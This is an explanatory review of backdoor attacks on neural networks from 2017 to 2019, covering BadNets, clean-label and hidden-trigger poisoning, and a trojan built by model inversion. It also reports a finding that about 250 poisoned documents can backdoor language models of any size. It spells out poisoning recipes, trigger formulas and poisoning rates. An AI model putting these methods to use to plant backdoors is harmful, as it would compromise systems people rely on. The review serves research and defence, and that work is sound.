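# Neural trojan and backdoor attacks on deep networks, 2017 to 2019

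## What is a neural trojan, and how are its cost and stealth measured?

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, trace the idea to 2013 but date the surge of research to 2017. BadNets, which planted backdoors by altering training images, appeared that year. So did the first version of an attack on already published models, which its inventors presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018.

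Neural trojans became a concern as more people used networks that others had trained. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) pointed out in *Neural Trojans* that training a large image network then took a few weeks even on a top graphics processor, so users increasingly bought or downloaded a finished one. These users could not tell what else the maker had trained the network to do.

### From pixels to a name

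A network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a fixed function φ, the neuron's output is

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

This output is the neuron's activation. Engineers choose φ and the arrangement of the layers, and training sets the weights, often many millions of them.

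Training starts from weights that do the job badly. The training program runs labelled examples through the network and computes an error E, which measures how far the outputs lie from the correct labels. It then works out the gradient ∇E, meaning how much the error would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that shrinks the error fastest:

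w ← w − α∇E

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. The program repeats these steps until the weights settle, a method called gradient descent. The method does not check whether the labels are correct, so if some training pictures pair a small stamp with the wrong label, reducing the error also builds that pairing into the weights.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three people become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

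*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes early layers that pick out edges and deeper layers that respond to more complex features of the picture. Researchers commonly divide the network accordingly into a feature extractor and a classifier. The feature extractor is everything up to the last few layers and turns a picture into a list of numbers. The classifier is the remaining layers and turns that list into an answer. In transfer learning, someone who has few pictures of their own can take a network trained on a huge collection, keep its feature extractor, and train only a new classifier. Replacing the classifier removes any trojan in it, but a trojan in the feature extractor may remain.

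### Trigger, payload and target class

Suppose a company buys a face recogniser for its front door. The network recognises ten employees and identifies them correctly in ordinary photographs. But whenever a photograph contains a small stamp, a four-by-four block of black and white pixels, the network outputs "Alice", whoever is standing there. The stamp is the trigger, outputting "Alice" is the payload, and Alice is the target class.

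In most published trojans, the trigger works on any input, but in some it works only on inputs from certain classes. The trigger doesn't have to be a stamp. Gao and colleagues give the example of black-framed glasses, and in Liu and colleagues' access-control example, the trigger is the face of a spy whom the network has learned to recognise as a member of staff. The payload is nearly always a wrong label, but it can also be running code.

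The vocabulary of neural trojans comes from chip security. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Its trigger is a condition rare enough that the chip passes its functional tests, and its payload is the effect once that condition occurs. Liu and colleagues, who drew the analogy in 2017, noted two differences. A chip designer can compare a suspect chip with a known good one, but the buyer of a network has no clean copy. Networks are also expected to make some mistakes, so a single odd answer does not prove tampering, whereas a circuit that makes a mistake is faulty. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) later joined the two ideas by putting the trojan in the circuitry that runs a network.

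Ordinary testing does not help much, since test pictures do not contain the trigger. The buyer also cannot try every possible trigger. A black and white pattern of four by four pixels can take 65,536 forms and fit in 9,409 places in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which makes more than 600 million combinations for this small kind of trigger alone.

Trojans are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses in a network that nobody has tampered with. To make an adversarial example, the attacker searches for a small change to one picture that changes the network's answer, and usually has to search again for the next picture. A trojan attacker creates the weakness, and can therefore choose a trigger that is convenient to carry and works on every picture. Gao and colleagues describe a borderline case, the universal adversarial patch, which is a computed pattern that fools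 an untouched network on many inputs. They call it a "ghost" backdoor. Its shape depends on the network, though, and it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger.

In ordinary data poisoning, an attacker might feed a spam filter bad examples until it fails on everybody's mail. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as availability poisoning and notes that routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals it. A trojaned model, by contrast, still handles normal inputs correctly. Sources disagree on how to classify attacks that change the answer for a few chosen pictures without adding a pattern. NIST classes them separately, as targeted poisoning, while Gao and colleagues count several of them as backdoors, with the chosen pictures as the triggers. The broader definition is more practical for comparing attacks, because in both cases the victim sees good test results and then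 a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

### Where an attacker gets in

Poisoning the training data requires less access than any other way of planting a trojan. Anyone who can post pictures where a dataset builder will collect them can attempt it, but the attacker controls neither the training nor the finished network, and the poisoned pictures may have to pass a human check.

A customer who lacks the computers or expertise to train a network can send the data to an outside trainer, who could change anything before returning the network. Gao and colleagues rate attacks by outsourced trainers as the easiest to carry out, with success rates usually close to 100%.

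An attacker can also download a popular published network, alter it and upload it again under a plausible name. But the attacker does not know what the next user will do with the network, and retraining may damage the trojan.

Software is another route of attack. Networks run on shared frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which depend on other people's packages, and malicious code in one of these can plant a backdoor even when an honest user trains on clean data. The attacker does not need to see the data or the network's design, and this route has more potential victims than any other. However, the attacker must first get the code into a widely used package.

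Finally, an attacker can target the hardware. Clements and Lao consider an attacker inside the chip supply chain who can read the design and all the weights of a finished network but has none of the training or test data. Hardware attacks can also happen after delivery. A program running on the same server as the network can flip bits of its weights in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, and inspecting the model file beforehand won't detect this.

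*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides the field by what the attacker tampers with: data, model, software library, individual neurons or hardware. Gao and colleagues add collaborative training, in which many participants train a shared network on their own devices and a few dishonest participants can corrupt it.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

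Nearly every paper on trojans reports clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class.

In an invented example, the face recogniser is tested on 1,000 photographs, 100 of each employee. The trojaned network identifies 960 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 96.0%. That figure means little without the score of a clean network trained in the same way. If the clean network gets 965 right, the trojan has lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which no buyer would notice.

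To find the attack success rate, the tester stamps the photographs and counts how often the network labels them "Alice". Alice's own 100 pictures should be excluded, because "Alice" is the right answer for them anyway. If the network labels 855 of the remaining 900 "Alice", the attack success rate is 855/900, or 95%. If her pictures were included, even a stamp that did nothing would score about 10%. Not all definitions in the literature specify this exclusion, and the one that Gao and colleagues give does not.

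The same 900 stamped photographs should then be run through the clean network. If it labels 18 of them (2%) "Alice", the trojan accounts for almost all of the 95%. But suppose the trigger is a pair of dark glasses, and Alice is the only employee who wears dark glasses in the training pictures. A clean network might well label 540 of the 900 "Alice". The 95% would then overstate what the attacker achieved, because 60% of the photographs would get that label without a trojan. The universal patches that fool unmodified networks are an extreme version of the same problem.

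As a related control, Chen and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), also tested their networks with a wrong trigger on inputs that did not belong to the target class, and held that the success rate should be 0%. Since a security system may reject an uncertain match, they counted an attack as successful only when the network gave the target class a probability above 0.85, so the softmax example above, at 0.84, would have failed. They dropped this threshold for the wrong trigger, because there it would have made their results look better.

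Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate is very informative alone. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks on the same networks and datasets. One of them, BppAttack, hides its trigger in slightly coarser colour values. With 0.3% of the training pictures poisoned, the attacked network had a clean accuracy of 88.3% on Imagenette, a small set of photographs, against 87.7% for a clean network. But the attack success rate was only 1%, so the network contained almost no working trojan.

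### What an attack costs

An attacker's cost has four components: access, data, computing time and skill. These have different units and papers seldom add them up, but an attack that needs little of one often needs a lot of another.

Access means what the attacker must be able to read or change. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control of the training data, its labels, the model's weights and the source code. NIST treats knowledge separately, from "white-box" attackers who know everything about the system to "black-box" attackers who can at most send it queries. Someone must also present the trigger to the network after deployment, and NIST describes backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data.

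Data requirements cover how many examples the attacker needs and whether they must come from the victim's own training set. Tajalli and colleagues achieved a 100% success rate by putting a plain stamp on only 150 of the 50,000 training pictures (0.3%) in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

Computing time ranges from weeks for a full training run to almost none for editing weights directly, with retraining a few layers in between. Skill is the hardest to quantify. An attacker can write a program to stamp pictures and change their labels in an afternoon, but altering a chip design unnoticed requires a specialist whose job gives them access to it.

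### Four senses of stealth

Authors use "stealthy" to mean quite different things. The first is that the network behaves normally on clean inputs, which is measured by clean accuracy. Almost every successful trojan meets this standard, so it does little to distinguish attacks.

The second is a trigger that people overlook, either in the poisoned training data or later, when the attacker uses it. A trigger can be much more visible at one stage than at the other. For Narcissus, an attack that keeps the labels of its poisoned pictures correct, Tajalli and colleagues found that the largest change to any pixel in CIFAR-10 was three times as big at the time of use as in the training pictures. This difference matters less when nobody is watching, as at an unattended door. Wang and colleagues report that less visible triggers usually succeed less often.

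Third, the weights and structure may pass inspection. An attacker who adds neurons to a network can leave every original weight untouched, but as Gao and colleagues observe, a user who compares the architecture with its specification will see the addition. Changes to the weights can also stand out. DFBA, which concentrates its backdoor in a single channel (a group of neurons that share weights) per layer, scored 17.8 on a measure of how strongly any one channel can affect the result, compared with 6.1 for a clean network. Grond, which was designed to be hidden in the weights, scored 3.6, lower than the clean network, but it belongs to a family of attacks whose triggers change the picture comparatively heavily. Every attack family that Tajalli and colleagues tested left more than a small trace in at least one of the picture, the activations and the weights, which is a good reason to distrust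 any claim of stealth based on one measurement.

The last sense is survival after fine-tuning, when the user trains the network further on their own data. Many users do this for reasons unrelated to trojans, and it can stop most triggers from working. Liu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and gave it a trojan that responded to printed digits. Retraining on legitimate data reduced the share of triggers that worked from more than 99% to less than 6%, and lowered accuracy on legitimate digits from 98% to 96%. Fine-tuning requires weights that the user can change, so it can't be used on a network fixed in a chip.

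## How were backdoors planted through training data, and how well could the poison be hidden?

The simplest way to plant a backdoor through training data is to stamp a trigger on some of the pictures, change their labels to the target class, and train the network as usual. For the face recogniser at the front door, the attacker would add the black and white stamp to photographs of the other nine employees, label them all "Alice" and mix them in with the ordinary photographs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, calls this a dirty-label attack because the poisoned pictures have the wrong labels.

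Training then pushes the network towards two goals at once. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, wrote them as a single sum, where x is a picture, y its correct label, v the trigger and t the target class:

maximise Σ log P(y | x) over the clean pictures + Σ log P(t | x + v) over the poisoned pictures

The network can minimize both parts of the sum with little trade-off. If it ignored the stamp, it would give the same answer for stamped and unstamped photographs of Bob, and one of those answers would count as an error. A few weights that respond to the stamp remove this error, and they barely affect accuracy on ordinary photographs, which contain no stamp.

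*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoored network as two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer selects which output to use. An attacker can't deliver this design to a customer who has specified the architecture, so the practical question was whether training could fit both tasks into the weights of one ordinary network.

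### Three attacks from 2017

*BadNets* was the first of several 2017 papers to present the general method as new. It appeared in August, followed by "Neural Trojans" in October and the paper by Chen and colleagues in December. Chen and colleagues list the other two as concurrent and independent work, along with the attack later presented at NDSS, which needs no training data. Chen and colleagues have a good claim to being the first to show that the method still works for an attacker who can only add a few pictures and knows nothing about the network.

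The attacker in *BadNets* is much more powerful. This outside trainer must keep the customer's network design but can change the data, the training settings and the weights. The customer accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on images the customer has held back.

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, on which their clean network reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image, so none could set it off by accident. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The trojaned networks missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger raised the network's label for every digit by one. That network's error rate was 0.56% on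 triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with the clean network's 0.50% on clean images.

Some of these attacks required changing the step size or batch size for training to converge, which an outside trainer can do but someone who only contributes images cannot. Gu and colleagues also did not try to minimise the amount of poisoned data. They reported that the attack still worked when triggered images made up "only" 10% of the training set, a large share by the standards of later work.

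Their more realistic test used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, which the network had to find in the scene and sort into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a clean network. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer who checked each class separately would probably have questioned.

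Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on a real stop sign near their office. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but a test on one sign is little evidence of how often it does.

The last experiment in *BadNets* tested whether a backdoor survives when a victim retrains the network for another task. The imagined victim downloads the trojaned US network, keeps its feature extractor, and trains the last three layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The backdoor partly survived. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built the same way from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker alone explains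 only a small part of the drop. The trigger made the retrained network less accurate but no longer steered it to a class chosen by the attacker.

The abstract of *BadNets* reports a larger drop for this test, 25%, which comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the end of the feature extractor) that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before handing the network over. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the clean network's accuracy on the same signs. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. Gu and colleagues describe this second drop as 3%, but by their own figures it was 4.4 points relative to the clean network and 6.6 relative to the unstrengthened one. Multiplying the weights by 100 lowered triggered accuracy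 to 30.8% and clean accuracy to 59.4%, low enough that the victim might well discard the model.

In "Neural Trojans", Liu and colleagues also assumed a dishonest supplier, here a vendor who sells a finished network. They added 864 images of the digit 4, printed in computer fonts, to 60,000 handwritten digits, making the poison 1.4% of the total, and trained ten networks, each with a different target digit. On average, 99.2% of new printed 4s produced the target, and clean accuracy was 97.77%, against 97.97% for a clean network. The average slightly overstates the attack's success, because one of the ten targets was 4, which a clean network might well have answered anyway. The trigger is also less flexible than a stamp, because it is a whole picture and the attacker cannot add it to somebody else's handwritten 7.

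In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with far less access. The attacker might be one dishonest member of a data-collection team, who can slip in some labelled pictures but cannot see the network or the rest of the training data. The researchers attacked a face recogniser trained from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people.

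Their attack with the fewest poisoned pictures used one photograph as its trigger. The attacker made five copies of it, randomly shifted each colour value by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, and labelled all five as another person. In ten repetitions, new noisy copies of the photograph always received the attacker's label. The attack added only five pictures to a training set of 600,000, but the backdoor is triggered only by images close to that photograph.

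A trigger that works for anybody took more pictures. One method blends a pattern k into a photograph x at a strength α between 0 and 1:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

A pattern of random noise blended into a picture at α = 0.2 is hard for a person to spot. With 115 such pictures in the training set, the trigger succeeded 53.7% of the time when the attacker later used it at the same strength, and 97.4% of the time at α = 0.5. The attacker can therefore keep the trigger faint in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and strengthen it later. Chen and colleagues did the same with a pair of purple sunglasses. They blended them faintly into 57 training photographs, showed them at full strength later, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network.

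The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. Large black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, succeeded only 7.25% of the time with 57 poisoned pictures, and needed around ten times as many to match the sunglasses. Physical glasses were harder to use as triggers. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles and found that the poison had to include real photographs of people wearing the glasses, not just digitally edited pictures. With the real sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures made the attack work every time for two of the five friends, but its success rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

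### One attack, two percentages

The sunglasses attack shows that a poisoning rate can be misleading. The 57 poisoned pictures were 0.0095% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but the training program did not sample the dataset evenly. To keep people with many video frames from dominating, it drew 90 pictures of each of the 1,283 people in every pass. That makes 115,470 pictures per pass, and 57 is about 0.05% of that.

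All 57 poisoned pictures were also labeled with the same person's name. The people in the dataset had about 470 pictures each on average, so for a typical target person the poison would make up 57 of 527 pictures, or 11%. About ten of the 90 pictures drawn for that person in each pass would then contain the sunglasses. Training ran for 450 passes, so the network would be trained on the trigger with the target label more than 4,000 times.

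If the company adds new people and the dataset grows to 6 million pictures, the same 57 pictures are only 0.00095% of the whole, but still 11% of the target person's pictures. An attack that required 1% of the whole dataset would need 6,000 pictures in the small dataset and 60,000 in the large one. Researchers who tried to hide the poison better did not all use the same denominator, and some of their comparisons change once the figures are converted to a common one.

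### Fainter triggers, but still the wrong labels

All three attacks from 2017 left evidence in the training set. A photograph of Bob labelled "Alice" looks wrong to anyone who knows them, however faint the sunglasses are.

Liao and colleagues tried to hide the trigger but still gave the poisoned pictures false labels. Their simpler trigger, a static mask, divides the picture into small squares and brightens one pixel in each, by 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 in the main experiments. To make the more elaborate trigger, an adaptive mask, the attacker goes through pictures of one class, such as "no entry" signs, and computes for each the smallest change that would make a network assign it to the target class. The attacker adds these changes up and limits the total so that no pixel moves by more than a set amount. The mask pushes every "no entry" sign part of the way towards the target class, and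 training on the poisoned pictures is meant to make the network misclassify the masked signs. An attacker who cannot see the victim's network can compute the mask on a substitute.

On German traffic signs, the adaptive mask usually succeeded more than 90% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by about 1% or less. It passed 90% even when the attacker had no access to the victim's network or data, using 6,000 poisoned pictures, or 2.8% of the training set. The static mask succeeded at most 88.2% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by up to 3.1%.

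A nearly invisible trigger therefore required thousands of pictures and a substitute network. It also limited the attacker's freedom, because each adaptive mask is made for one pair of classes. Liao and colleagues note that a strong enough adaptive mask fools a network without any poisoning, so part of the attack's success may come from the mask rather than the poisoning. They also considered an attacker who poisons a network while its owner keeps updating it. In that setting, the backdoor gradually fades once the attacker stops supplying poisoned data.

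### Poison with correct labels

Hiding the trigger does little good if the labels reveal the attack. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed this with a crude check in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They put 100 dirty-label images into the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to identify training images with improbable labels. The 300 most suspicious included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were clearly mislabelled.

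An attacker can keep the labels correct by stamping only pictures that already belong to the target class, but this attack mostly fails. If every stamped photograph labelled "Alice" really shows Alice, the network can recognise her by her face, so training does little to make it rely on the stamp. When Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the pictures in the target class (1,250 of 5,000), the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

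Their solution was to make the stamped pictures hard to recognise by any other means. The attacker takes a picture x with correct label y and a separately trained network with weights θ, and looks for a nearby picture x′ on which that network does as badly as possible:

x′ = the picture that maximises the error E(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial examples are normally used to fool a trained network, but here they are added to the training set with their correct labels and a stamp in the corner. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, which is equivalent to changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5 out of 255, and every picture they inspected still matched its label. They also used a generative network to blend each picture slightly towards another class, but this worked less well. They suspected that the blurred pictures had too few features left, so a network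 could learn to follow the stamp when other features were missing without learning to follow it on a clear picture of something else.

Turner and colleagues checked the explanation by tracking the error on the poisoned pictures during training. The network soon classified the pictures correctly with the stamp, but its error on the same pictures without the stamp stayed high throughout, so it was relying on the stamp. When they poisoned every picture in the target class, the network misclassified that whole class whenever the stamp was missing, which any ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

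With 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set), the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, and clean accuracy did not visibly change. When Turner and colleagues reran the dirty-label attack from *BadNets* on the same data, 75 images were enough for a very effective backdoor, so correct labels made the attack weaker and less reliable at that count.

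If the stamp was also faint, the attacker had to poison 300 pictures, 0.6% of the training set. As in the face experiments, the attacker could recover much of the loss by using a fully visible stamp later, which worked nearly always wherever the faint one worked at least 20% of the time. Many training programs randomly flip and crop pictures, which made a stamp in one corner essentially useless. Putting a copy in all four corners solved this problem, and flipping and cropping then helped the attack, perhaps because they made the pictures harder to learn.

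The attacker also needs more knowledge. Turner and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and training procedure and can get similar data. Their attack still worked, though less well, when they prepared the poison with a different architecture and a different dataset.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, managed without any of this. They left the target-class pictures recognisable and added a weak signal across the whole image. For handwritten digits this was a ramp, a background that brightens slowly from left to right. In column j of an image with m columns, it adds

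v(j) = jΔ/m

so that Δ sets the brightness at the right-hand edge. They used Δ = 30, which is hard to see against the dark background. On traffic signs, which have busier backgrounds, they used a faint wave pattern instead. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, and at the time of use can add the signal to an input from any class.

Success depended heavily on the target digit. With 30% of the target digit's training images poisoned, the ramp succeeded 73% of the time when the target was 9 and 49% when it was 7. With 20% poisoned, the rate for target 4 was only 23%, and below 20% the attack quickly stopped working. Doubling the ramp's strength at test time raised success to between 86% and 99% with 40% poisoned. On traffic signs, the strongest signal succeeded 78% to 93% of the time, but Barni and colleagues averaged these rates over the seven classes that were easiest to attack,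 so the rates overstate what an attacker could expect in general.

Barni and colleagues said that poisoning with correct labels takes ten times as much poison, comparing their own 20% to 40% with the 1% to 4% that Liao and colleagues needed. But their figure is a share of one digit's images, while the figure from Liao and colleagues is a share of the whole training set. The ten digits are roughly equally frequent, so 20% to 40% of one digit is 2% to 4% of the whole set, about the same as in the attack by Liao and colleagues. The 1,200 to 2,400 images that Barni and colleagues altered are still far more than the 75 that a dirty-label attack needed on CIFAR-10, although the datasets and triggers differ. Keeping the labels correct does seem to require more poison, but the factor of ten is not a reliable measure of how much more.

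Turner's group and Barni's group both present the clean-label backdoor as new. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) credits Turner's group with the first one. The dates support this, since a version of the Turner paper was circulating in 2018, before Barni's group published theirs in February 2019.

### A trigger that never appears in the training data

In the clean-label attacks above, the poisoned pictures still contain the trigger, however faint. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it from the training set. Their victim uses transfer learning and trains only a new last layer. That layer's input is the list of numbers the feature extractor computes from each picture, so the attacker only has to make a poisoned picture produce the wrong list.

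Suppose the attacker wants pictures of a lighter to come out as "bee" whenever they contain a small coloured patch. The attacker pastes the patch on a picture of a lighter and calls the result s. Then, starting from an ordinary picture b of a bee, the attacker searches for a picture z that looks like the bee but has nearly the same features as the patched lighter. With f as the feature extractor:

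minimise ‖f(z) − f(s)‖², subject to no colour value in z differing from b by more than 16 out of 255

z looks like a bee and is correctly labelled "bee", but the numbers the last layer receives for it are typical of a patched lighter. Training moves the boundary between the classes to put z on the bee side, and real patched lighters end up there too. One such picture would only work for one lighter with the patch in one place, so Saha and colleagues prepared 100 at a time and kept changing the lighters and the position of the patch during the search. This took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

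They tested ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class. Clean accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% without poison. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture and sent 56.3% of source pictures to the target class. In an unpoisoned network, the same patch caused errors on 1.3%. Saha and colleagues also ran the *BadNets* recipe, with visible patches and false labels, in the same setting:

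| Poisoned pictures added | Success with hidden trigger and correct labels | Success with visible trigger and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

Hiding the trigger required almost no extra poisoned pictures here, but it limited the attack in other ways. The poison targets the features that one particular network computes, so the attacker has to know which pre-trained network the victim will use, and the victim has to leave most of it unchanged. Saha and colleagues tested this by preparing the poison for an earlier layer. When the victim retrained only the last layer, 49.6% of patched pictures went to the wrong class, and this dropped to 35.4% when the victim retrained the last three. The attack also works best when the patch only has to work on pictures from one chosen class. In a network with 20 classes,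 69.3% of patched pictures from a single chosen class were classified as the target, but only 30.7% were when the attacker wanted the patch to work on every class.

Dependence on a fixed feature extractor seriously limits the hidden-trigger attack. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) reported in *Sleeper Agent* that the attack is ineffective when the victim trains a network from scratch. Their own method works in that setting, including on ImageNet and against networks the attacker cannot see. The hidden-trigger attack imitates features, whereas theirs alters the poisoned pictures so that training on them shifts the weights in the same direction as openly triggered, mislabelled pictures would. This takes considerably more work than stamping and relabelling, since the attacker also selects which pictures to alter and retrains a stand-in network along the way to keep the calculation up to date.

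### How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes clean-label attacks as generally needing a higher poisoning rate and achieving a lower success rate. That fits the early attacks, but *Narcissus* (2022) is a strong exception. It manipulated a network by poisoning 0.5% of the target class, which was 0.05% of the training set, or 25 pictures in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The attacker needs representative examples of the target class but no knowledge of the other classes. Turner's and Barni's groups therefore needed extra poison largely because of their methods, and better-designed triggers have since removed much of that need.

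Whether a backdoor depends on the proportion of poisoned examples or on their absolute number matters more for language models, because their training sets are enormous and come largely from the open internet. Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training assumed an attacker who controls some percentage of the text. On that assumption, the quantity of clean text would protect large models well.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training sets grew in proportion to model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). About 250 poisoned documents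 were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. If the attack had required a fixed share of the text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest training set would have needed nearly 11,000 for the largest. In smaller experiments, the team also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the placement of the poison. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning instead of pre-training.

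An absolute count is therefore a better measure than a percentage of how much poison an attack on a language model needs, and a very small percentage is much less reassuring. The result may not hold for every attack on images, though. With 400 hidden-trigger images, Saha and colleagues succeeded 69.3% of the time against a network with 20 classes, but only 36% of the time against one with 1,000 classes. Using 1,000 poisoned images raised the success rate against the larger network to 63.4%. The 1,000-class tests involved more clean data as well as more classes than the 20-class test, so we can't tell which of the two made the attack harder.

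## How did the NDSS 2018 attack trojan a published model without its training data?

Data poisoning only works on a network that hasn't been trained yet. Many attackers will instead find a trained network on a model-sharing site, where the owner has published the weights but not the training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues showed how to trojan such a network using nothing else from its owner. The team, from Purdue and Nanjing universities, is not the one that wrote "Neural Trojans".

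The attacker in this threat model can read and change every weight, but has no training or test data and played no part in the original training. Liu and colleagues imagine someone who downloads a company's self-driving network, trains it to make a U-turn whenever a particular sign is by the road, and uploads it again.

Liu and colleagues' main example is VGG-Face, a public 38-layer face recogniser that chooses among 2,622 people. They aimed to make it label anyone carrying the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley. They used the original training data only to check the results, and tested the trigger on people from that data and on strangers from another photograph collection. Strangers are easier to mislabel because the unmodified network gives them names with less confidence. It labelled two celebrities from outside its training set as other people with a confidence of only 0.33 and 0.05,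 while the correct name for someone in the training set can score 0.99.

The attacker needs a trigger that the network can learn with few changes, and a substitute for the missing training photographs. Liu and colleagues produced both by model inversion. If an attacker instead stamped faces from the internet, labelled them all "A.J. Buckley" and continued the training, the weights would shift to suit the new pictures, and there would be no clean pictures of the other 2,621 people to correct them.

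### Gradient descent on the picture

Model inversion does the reverse of training: it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture until a chosen neuron reaches a chosen value. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient, which now measures how much the error would change if each pixel, rather than each weight, changed slightly.

Earlier researchers had used model inversion to extract confidential information from models, including one of how genes affect a patient's response to drugs. Liu and colleagues used it to generate the trigger from a neuron inside the network and replacement training pictures from the output neurons. Their released code uses the same script for both. To switch from triggers to training pictures, the user changes the target layer from FC6, an internal layer, to FC8, the output layer, and disables the few lines that confine the search to the trigger area.

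### Computing the trigger

The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape and position. The mask M records this choice as a grid the size of the picture, with 1 wherever the trigger may go and 0 everywhere else. Liu and colleagues tried a square, the Apple logo and a watermark spread across the whole picture. The search, rather than the attacker, determines the colours inside the shape.

The program fills the masked area with random values, sets the rest of the picture to 0, and runs it through the network as far as the chosen layer. It then calculates how far the selected neurons are from their target values:

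C(x) = (v₁ − f₁(x))² + (v₂ − f₂(x))² + …

Here x is the picture, f₁(x) is the value of the first selected neuron for that picture, and v₁ is the value the attacker wants it to have. Further terms cover any other selected neurons. The cost C is zero when every neuron is on target. The program reduces it by repeating the update

x ← x − α(∂C/∂x ∘ M)

where ∂C/∂x is the gradient of the cost for every pixel, α is the step size, and ∘ multiplies two grids position by position. Multiplying by M sets the gradient to zero outside the trigger, so those pixels stay at 0. The search ends when the cost falls below a threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

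An invented example with three pixels shows the effect of the mask. The neuron's value is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃, its target is 10, and the mask covers only the first two pixels. All three pixels start at 0, so the squared error is 100 and its gradient is (−40, 20, −60). The mask changes the gradient to (−40, 20, 0), so the third pixel never changes, even though it has the largest weight. With a step size of 0.05, the pixels become (2, −1, 0) and the neuron rises from 0 to 5. The next two steps raise it to 7.5 and then 8.75.

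The target value can be higher than the neuron ever reaches, so in practice the search raises the neuron's value as high as it can. In one illustration, Liu and colleagues set the target to 100, and the search raised the value from 0.1 to 10, which they considered large enough.

Liu and colleagues also say that confining the search to the mask leaves the rest of the picture with little influence on the neuron. This can't be quite right, because the search changes no weights and the later retraining doesn't change the layers before the neuron, so other pixels affect it exactly as much as before. The search only finds a pattern whose effect is large in comparison.

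### Choosing a neuron the trigger can move

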